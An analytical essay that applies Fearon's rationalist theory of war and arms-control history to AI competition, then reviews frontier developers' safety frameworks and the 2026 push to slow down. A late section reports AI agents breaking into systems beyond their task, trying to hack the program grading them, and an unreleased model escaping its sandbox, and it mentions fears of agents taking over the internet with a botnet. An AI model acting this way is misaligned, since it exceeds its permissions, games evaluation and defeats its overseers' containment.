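In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. Both sides lose something in a war, so whatever the result, both would have done better to agree to it beforehand and not fight. One side's expectation of gain doesn't fully explain war, because that side could have demanded a similar gain in negotiations. The lack of a world government explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why attacking is better than a deal.

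In Fearon's example, two states have to divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which would cost each state $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. A more expensive war would widen the range of splits that both prefer to fighting.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach a deal. The first is private information. If both states are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could try to compare their strength, but each has a reason to exaggerate, so neither can simply believe the other.

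Russia and Japan had this problem in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more than Russia did about how good the Japanese army had become, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat Japan.

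The other reason is that states can't always rely on each other's promises, even when neither is hiding anything. A shift in power can then ruin a deal that both want. Suppose, extending Fearon's example, that two states have $100 to divide every year for three years, and that the winner of a war takes all the money from then on. State A and state B each have an even chance of winning today, and war still costs each $20. A war now is worth 0.5 × 300 − 20 = $130 to each state. An even split every year would give each $150, so both prefer it.

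But A is getting stronger, and from next year it would win a war 90% of the time. War would then be worth 0.1 × 200 − 20 = $0 to B, so A could keep all the money in the last two years and B would have no reason to fight. Even if A gives B the entire first $100, B can count on only that $100 from peace. It can expect $130 from attacking now, so it attacks.

A smaller shift would not break the deal. If B's chance of winning fell only to 30%, war next year would still be worth 0.3 × 200 − 20 = $40 to B, so A would have to leave B at least that much. With the first year's $100, B could get $140 from peace. In this example, the deal breaks down only if B's chance falls below 25%.

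B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. Fearon sees a similar fear among German leaders in 1914, who were worried about Russia's growing military power. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, though, so Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself. A rising state can sometimes remove the danger by giving up part of its new strength. European states that gained territory occasionally let their rivals gain some too, which made a preventive attack less attractive.

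An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can usually punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't. Fearon thinks few wars have started purely for this reason, but a large first-strike advantage leaves less room for a deal.

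The theory leaves out irrational leaders, and leaders who benefit from a war while other people die in it. Fearon accepts that both matter. But if even rational leaders who understand the danger of war can fail to avoid it, convincing governments that AI is dangerous may not be enough to make them hold back.

Fearon also doubts that two states would have much trouble with a pure stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does, because they could talk to each other. If he is right, a failure by the United States and China to agree on AI would suggest that they disagree about the danger or don't trust each other to keep a deal as their power changes.

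### Bans on weapons and on war

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments adopted three declarations against particular weapons. They agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, not to use projectiles designed solely to spread poisonous gas, and not to use bullets that expand in the body.

The balloon ban was an early attempt to restrict a weapon before it became important in war. The American delegate William Crozier opposed making the ban permanent because future aircraft might bomb accurately enough to shorten wars. Governments renewed it in 1907, but several major powers, including Germany and France, did not join. Italian airmen dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, and air forces destroyed cities in the Second World War.

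The gas ban failed in 1915, when Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium and argued that the declaration covered only projectiles. Both sides soon fired gas shells as well, and gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war. Armies have mostly kept the ban on expanding bullets, which was easy to accept because ordinary bullets do nearly the same job.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. Many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice they were promising only not to use these weapons first. Italy broke that promise in Ethiopia in 1935, and Japan broke it in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China had much ability to retaliate with gas.

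In the Second World War, the European powers hardly used gas on the battlefield, although they had large stocks of it and were fighting for survival. Fear of retaliation explains Germany's restraint against enemy armies better than moral scruples do, since Germany murdered enormous numbers of people with gas in its death camps. German chemists had discovered nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but German experts wrongly believed the Allies had them too. In Fearon's examples, ignorance of the enemy's strength leads to war, but here it probably helped prevent escalation.

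Gas also had military drawbacks, since it could blow back and slow an advancing army. The Protocol may have helped by discouraging officers from planning to use gas, but nobody can separate its effect from these other causes. The war shows that bitter enemies can refrain from using a weapon if each can retaliate and neither expects the weapon to bring victory.

Later chemical attacks fit this pattern. Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s, when Iran couldn't respond on the same scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, banned possession and created an international body of inspectors. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. That total leaves out any stocks members hid. Investigators found that Syrian forces carried out further chemical attacks after Syria joined in 2013.

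#### The pact that outlawed war

In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. More than 60 countries eventually joined, including Germany, Italy and Japan. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939. The pact had no means of enforcement, and historians have often treated it as a joke.

The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro defended the 1928 pact in *The Internationalists* (2017). They argue that before 1928, international law let a country that won a war keep the land it had taken. After the pact, other governments increasingly refused to recognise conquests, beginning with Japan's in Manchuria. When the Second World War ended, the winners reversed most of the conquests made since 1928, although the Soviet Union kept much of what it had taken.

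Hathaway and Shapiro calculate that the average state had a 1.33% chance of losing territory to conquest in any given year between 1816 and 1928, and a 0.17% chance after 1948. The expected frequency fell from about once in 75 years to about once in 590.

The fall is large, but much else changed after 1945. Nuclear weapons made wars between great powers far more dangerous, the United States protected many smaller countries, and trade became an easier way to get rich than conquest. The political scientist Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to take over whole countries had become rare, but that states still seized small pieces of territory. The pact may have changed what governments considered legitimate, but it took a world war and stronger institutions for it to have much effect on what they did. An early promise on AI might likewise fail for years and still become the basis of a later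 rule, but that would be of little help if the first failure were catastrophic.

### Whether war has declined

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, the leading source of figures on organised violence, counted 65 conflicts in 2025 in which at least one side was a state, the most since its records began in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Eight were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record. Thirteen conflicts each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the highest number since 1992.

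The university counted about 244,600 deaths from organised violence that year. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses data from the same programme and gives a total of more than 255,000. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths, about 62% of all deaths in battle.

These figures are a problem for the view that war is dying out, which the psychologist Steven Pinker made famous in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Pinker's argument is mainly about the risk to each person, though, and that risk was still far lower in 2025, at about 3 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, than in the Second World War, at roughly 500 per 100,000 a year. *The puzzle of war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says nuclear deterrence and the higher value people now place on life have made large wars between states rarer, though not impossible.

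Statisticians also object that world wars are so rare that a long gap between them may be due to chance. If one had a 1% chance of starting each year, the world would have a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from the earlier pattern.

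The absence of a third world war is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. Leaders may still have become more restrained, and historians have evidence besides the dates of wars, such as leaders' own accounts of why they backed down in a nuclear crisis.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the system of control was working.

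The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first. Otherwise it would have had to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans kept their weapons and the knowledge of how to build more. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Hatz reports several explanations for the failure, including growing hostility between the two countries, excessive secrecy and concerns about sovereignty. Hatz also cites a study that concludes the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

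Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Salib describes a similar obstacle when warning that China won't accept permanent second place in AI.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, did much better. Most members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, the number of nuclear-armed countries has stayed well below what President Kennedy feared. According to the study cited by Hatz, the treaty became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop weapons from spreading further. The superpowers kept their own arsenals and asked other countries for most of the restraint, so the treaty is a poor precedent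 for rivals giving up what they are competing over.

The superpowers later cut their arsenals, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. Most of the cuts came after relations between Washington and Moscow improved, and treaties with inspections helped each side trust that the other was making them. Both countries kept enough weapons to destroy each other, so neither had to give up its ability to deter an attack.

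#### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the main limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China.

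China has consistently refused to negotiate nuclear cuts with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

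The Arms Control Association points out that the five main nuclear powers had already said the same thing about nuclear war in 2022, and that their formal talks since 2010 have produced no tangible results on disarmament. It wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia return to serious negotiations.

Even without the treaty, the two countries could compete to build more weapons and still be too afraid to fire them. Building and use are harder to separate with AI, because a dangerous system could escape its developer's control during testing, before anyone had decided to use it.

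### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans landmines designed to kill or injure people. Members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and Finland alone destroyed about a million after joining in 2012. Russia, the United States and China never joined.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's neighbours began to think they might need mines to slow an attack. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 2025, Finland left in January 2026, and Poland followed in February. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was leaving too, although the treaty doesn't let a country's withdrawal take effect while it is at war.

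These governments had shown real restraint for years, at some sacrifice, and openly gave it up when the threat grew. They are a better precedent for a developer that drops a safeguard than the Soviet Union, which never intended to keep its promise on biological weapons. A cautious developer may face similar pressure from a rival that never accepted the limit. But about 160 countries remain in the treaty, most of them far from Russia. The withdrawals suggest that a partial ban is likely to fail first among the members who feel most threatened by those outside it. For AI, those could be the members whose restraint matters most.

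### Whether anyone can win an AI race

People who want the United States to race argue that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. The first country to have it might gain such an advantage in weapons, espionage and research that others could never catch up. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States.

Superintelligence might also shift power further and faster than anything in Fearon's historical examples. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, applies his theory and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A country falling behind might attack its rival's data centres while it still could, because it wouldn't trust any promise about how the rival would behave after winning. The deterrence scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose relies on the threat of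 such attacks.

The three-year example works only if superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. A country that could still destroy its rival's cities would keep a good deal of bargaining power, however far behind it was in AI, and would have much less reason to attack early. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could find and disable hidden missile submarines, or how soon. But leaders might act on the belief that it could, even if they were wrong.

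#### Chips and talks

The rivalry is already shaping policy. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. A rule published in November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

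*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule is meant to close a way around existing restrictions. Many members of Congress want to go further. One Senate proposal would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

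The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen. Trump said there that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

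Rivals can cooperate while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and continued to build missiles. Rival AI developers could still prevent an accident by exchanging test methods, although Hatz describes research on nuclear safety suggesting that such help becomes harder to give as the technology becomes more complex. Useful help then requires close technical cooperation, which takes trust because it may expose secrets.

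Chip controls could help or hinder a later agreement. The United States could offer to relax them in return for limits on training. But if they widen the American lead, they may convince China that it has to catch up before it can get a fair deal. The controls could also slow both countries if American developers felt safe enough to take more care. The developers would have to give up some of their lead to work on safety, though, and a government that has just gained a lead may prefer to keep it.

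Hatz also reports that researchers generally don't think AI competition as a whole is an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. A lead in medical AI doesn't threaten anyone the way a lead in missiles does. Hatz reviews one model of a technology race in which investment in safety can even increase the risk, if it encourages a country to deploy an immature system sooner.

#### A race that nobody wins

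The main counterargument is that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't control. If a superintelligence escaped human control, it would matter little to Americans whether it came from California or Beijing.

This is a strong argument for both countries to stop together, but a weaker one for either to stop alone. Suppose the United States values winning with the system under control at 100, a controlled Chinese victory at 20 and a loss of control at 0. If China races alone, it has a 40% chance of losing control, so staying out is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 to the United States. If the United States joins, it has an even chance of finishing first, so a controlled outcome is worth 60 on average, but the hurry raises the risk of losing control to 60%. Joining is therefore worth 0.4 × 60 = 24.

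So the United States joins the race, even though a catastrophe is now more likely than not. An agreement in which both countries stop would be better if it were worth more than 24. Staying out alone would be better only if a second racer raised the risk above 80%.

The result also depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. If the United States valued it at 50 instead of 20, staying out would be worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, the same as joining (0.4 × 75 = 30). As in the 2013 race model, hostility between the competitors can matter as much as the technology.

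Supporters of a race therefore have to assume that the rival will continue whatever the other side does, that the winner will probably be able to control what it builds, and that coming second would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe. They must also assume that a lead would last long enough to be useful, though a rival might erase it within months by spying or copying methods.

If their opponents want more than a warning, they have to show that either the risk of losing control is high or a second racer adds a great deal to it, and that both governments could come to believe this. If they want a mutual halt, they also need checks good enough for each country to accept the other's word.

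### Agreeing before the balance shifts

In July 2026 the organisers of a new initiative called for limits to be worked out early. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) says in its summary that governments, AI companies and security experts should shape AI together before today's choices narrow their later options.

History offers some support for acting early. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed them there, and no country is known to have done so since. But missiles on land and in submarines could already reach any target, so the superpowers had little need for bombs in space. The 1899 balloon ban is less encouraging. Governments accepted it when aircraft were nearly useless in war, but the most powerful lost interest as aircraft improved.

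Fearon's theory suggests why signing a treaty early isn't enough. In the three-year example, A and B could agree on the first day to share the money equally, but A would still have good reason to break the agreement in the second year. A treaty that limited how strong A could become would work better. If it kept B's chance of winning a war at 25% or more, B would have no reason to attack, even if it didn't trust A to share. For AI, this favours early limits on what determines how far one country can pull ahead, such as the computing power used to train its largest models, over promises about how the winner would treat everyone else.

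## What AI developers have done with their own safeguards

Frontier developers have made public promises about their safeguards since 2023. Their conduct since then is more direct evidence about AI than any precedent, although three years is a short record. Much of that record concerns Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed rules for itself and a log of its changes to them.

### Promises with a trigger

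In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause.

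Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 required stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need.

An if-then promise is easy to make because the developer gives up nothing until a model meets the condition. This also makes it hard to tell, in the early years, whether the developer will keep the promise.

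In a post on the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that other companies would copy the policy. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade rivals and governments to act too.

Other companies copied it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 rated models' risk from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Under it, OpenAI would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated critical. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, which defined levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection.

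#### Exceptions for a rival's behaviour

All three companies allowed themselves exceptions to their safeguards if a rival was less careful. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how Anthropic's exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then make the case for regulation to the US government.

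In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

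These exceptions make sense in a stag hunt, where holding back is the better choice only if the other side holds back too. But they let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else, and each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies an exception.

#### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the point at which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that point. Four more companies signed later.

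Compliance was uneven. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished it in August 2025. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published safety results for it weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians called this a breach of the Seoul promises, but neither Google nor any of these other companies faced a penalty.

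Publishing a safety framework is easier than keeping the promise not to develop an intolerably risky model, which would require a real sacrifice. Each company sets its own thresholds and runs most of the tests, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any company should have stopped developing a model.

### The safeguards that held

In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as its policy called for. It could no longer rule out that the model was past the threshold for helping with biological weapons, though it hadn't established that it was. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

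Anthropic has kept these protections ever since. It says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers and that the cost to the company was reasonable. Some other developers have introduced similar filters for biological weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as high-risk in biology and added safeguards, although it had no definite evidence that the product had reached the threshold for high risk.

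Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, according to its own log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the only insiders the standard did not cover were the most sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, removed all sophisticated insiders from the standard, so Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop one of its own skilled employees from stealing a model.

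The same log includes some lapses from the policy's first year. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and others weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, and a three-day delay is trivial, but it responded to the delay partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting lapses that nobody outside could have found, but the episode also shows how easily a company can rewrite a rule it has trouble keeping.

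OpenAI failed to keep a more expensive promise, made in July 2023, to spend over the next four years a fifth of the computing power it had secured on learning how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the computing power.

Filters against biological weapons inconvenience few customers, whereas safety research takes computing power that a company could use for its products. These cases therefore support the view that developers keep safeguards that require little sacrifice and drop those that require a lot. There are only a few cases, though, and people inside OpenAI may have had other reasons for breaking up the team.

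### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which no longer implies that the company would pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this the biggest change. Anthropic also stopped promising to protect its model weights against theft by foreign states, and instead recommends such protection for the whole industry.

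#### Anthropic's three reasons

Anthropic's post gives three reasons for the change. One is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

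Another reason is that federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, although Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer.

The remaining reason is that a company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which says that defending weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

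The ambiguity is a serious problem, and it resembles Barrett and Dannenberg's games, where groups that didn't know the threshold failed to avoid disaster. But Anthropic could have responded to ambiguity by being more cautious, as it did with ASL-3. The impossibility of some safeguards is a weaker reason. It might soon have required Anthropic to pause, but it doesn't explain why pausing would have been wrong, because a promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready is meant for that situation.

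Anthropic argues that if it paused, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This is the collective action problem again, and Williams and Freund agree that it is real. But it was not new in 2026. Anthropic had rivals when it wrote its first policy, and the second version already included an exception to account for them.

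#### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic's old policy required it to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The change to this requirement came at an awkward time, because Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold. When it announced on 10 February 2026 that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it, the company admitted that this conclusion relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

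Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic kept only a higher one, which a model reaches when it can compress two years of AI progress into one year, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it didn't use the change to avoid explaining itself that time. But when a company changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have good reason to doubt that it will keep the next one.

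Anthropic may already be close to the higher threshold. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). METR's baseline may differ from the one in the policy, so this doesn't establish that Anthropic is near the threshold. If Anthropic does cross it, the policy commits the company to pursue certain safety goals but doesn't require it to pause.

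#### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself, and promises a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. They explain why Anthropic thinks it is acceptable to proceed, and identify any gap between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

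Williams and Freund initially disliked the new version but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would make it fall behind. It could keep the promise on paper and use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, which they see as the honest one, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

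They also see losses from the change. A pause would have been costly, so it would have been a believable sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and it might have prompted governments to act. A report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk while justifying a release won't have the same effect. Anthropic also let people believe that the old promise was firmer than it was, and other companies may now use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, since only narrow conditions trigger an outside review.

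The new starting point may matter more than it seems. Under the old policy, Anthropic would apply strong safeguards unless rivals failed to. It now waits to apply the most demanding ones until rivals do too or it has a clear lead. In the version of the two-developer example with a shared risk of catastrophe, if each developer holds back until it sees the other press on, both hold back and get 3. If each presses on until it sees the other hold back, both press on and get −2. Anthropic can reply that its rivals were already pressing on, in which case both rules lead to the same result.

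Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April, states more clearly that Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but every company has that freedom, and stating it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. None of these three revisions restored the promise to pause.

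### The call to slow down in September 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents did more than any policy to put a slowdown on the agenda. The agents broke into systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing models.

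Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the attack. Executives reportedly wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without the appropriate security checks. If so, OpenAI weakened a safeguard under time pressure without announcing a change in policy.

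In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI threatened humanity. Dario Amodei then published an essay arguing that developers had to slow down.

#### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why Anthropic's chief executive changed his mind. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

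Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He has a point, but waiting also gave Anthropic more to lose from a pause. By the time the models were worth slowing down to study, the company had hundreds of thousands of business customers and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

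The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

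Anthropic committed only to the first step, admitting evaluators, much as banks already work with embedded supervisors. The evaluators would make any later promise to slow down easier to trust, but admitting them doesn't slow anyone down. Slowing down would require the greatest sacrifice, and that part of the plan still depended on other people.

#### Support and resistance

Sam Altman of OpenAI called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk agreed that AI development needed to slow down, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, also endorsed the call. Altman added that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a law or an exemption from competition rules. OpenAI also said it would put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work.

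ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. Some other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety alone. President Trump also resisted.

Altman said pacing would be worth its "significant costs" and that progress would still be rapid. But it is easy to agree to pacing in principle when nobody has set a speed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman later described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

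### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a document that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The commitments themselves are titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

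The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. The staff running those controls would have the power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside experts would assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board would review progress reports.

These measures are useful and apply to Meta and xAI as well as to companies that had asked for them. But according to Duball, the companies agreed to audits and controls but not to a slower pace, and nobody announced any means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start.

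The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI partly repeats old commitments. Seven companies made broadly similar promises to President Biden's White House in July 2023, including outside testing before release. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race will reduce the danger.

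The accord also took the place of a law. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress was deadlocked. Britain's voluntary agreements with tobacco companies similarly took the place of binding rules, though some AI companies, unlike the tobacco industry, have asked for such rules.

### Whether anyone slowed down

Anthropic released two flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, three months after pausing frontier training. Competition between the companies looked much the same to customers as it had before the pause.

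On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. Anthropic said the delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

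Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It continued to sell its existing models.

Anthropic's six-week training delay was voluntary. No law required it, no rival had promised to match it, and Amodei said no incident at Anthropic had caused it. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it by delaying that long.

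The sacrifice may be smaller than that. Anthropic's next model will benefit from any improvements its researchers make while they wait, and better security also protects its business. Its shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days but chose 14 for Anthropic, and said the period might grow over time.

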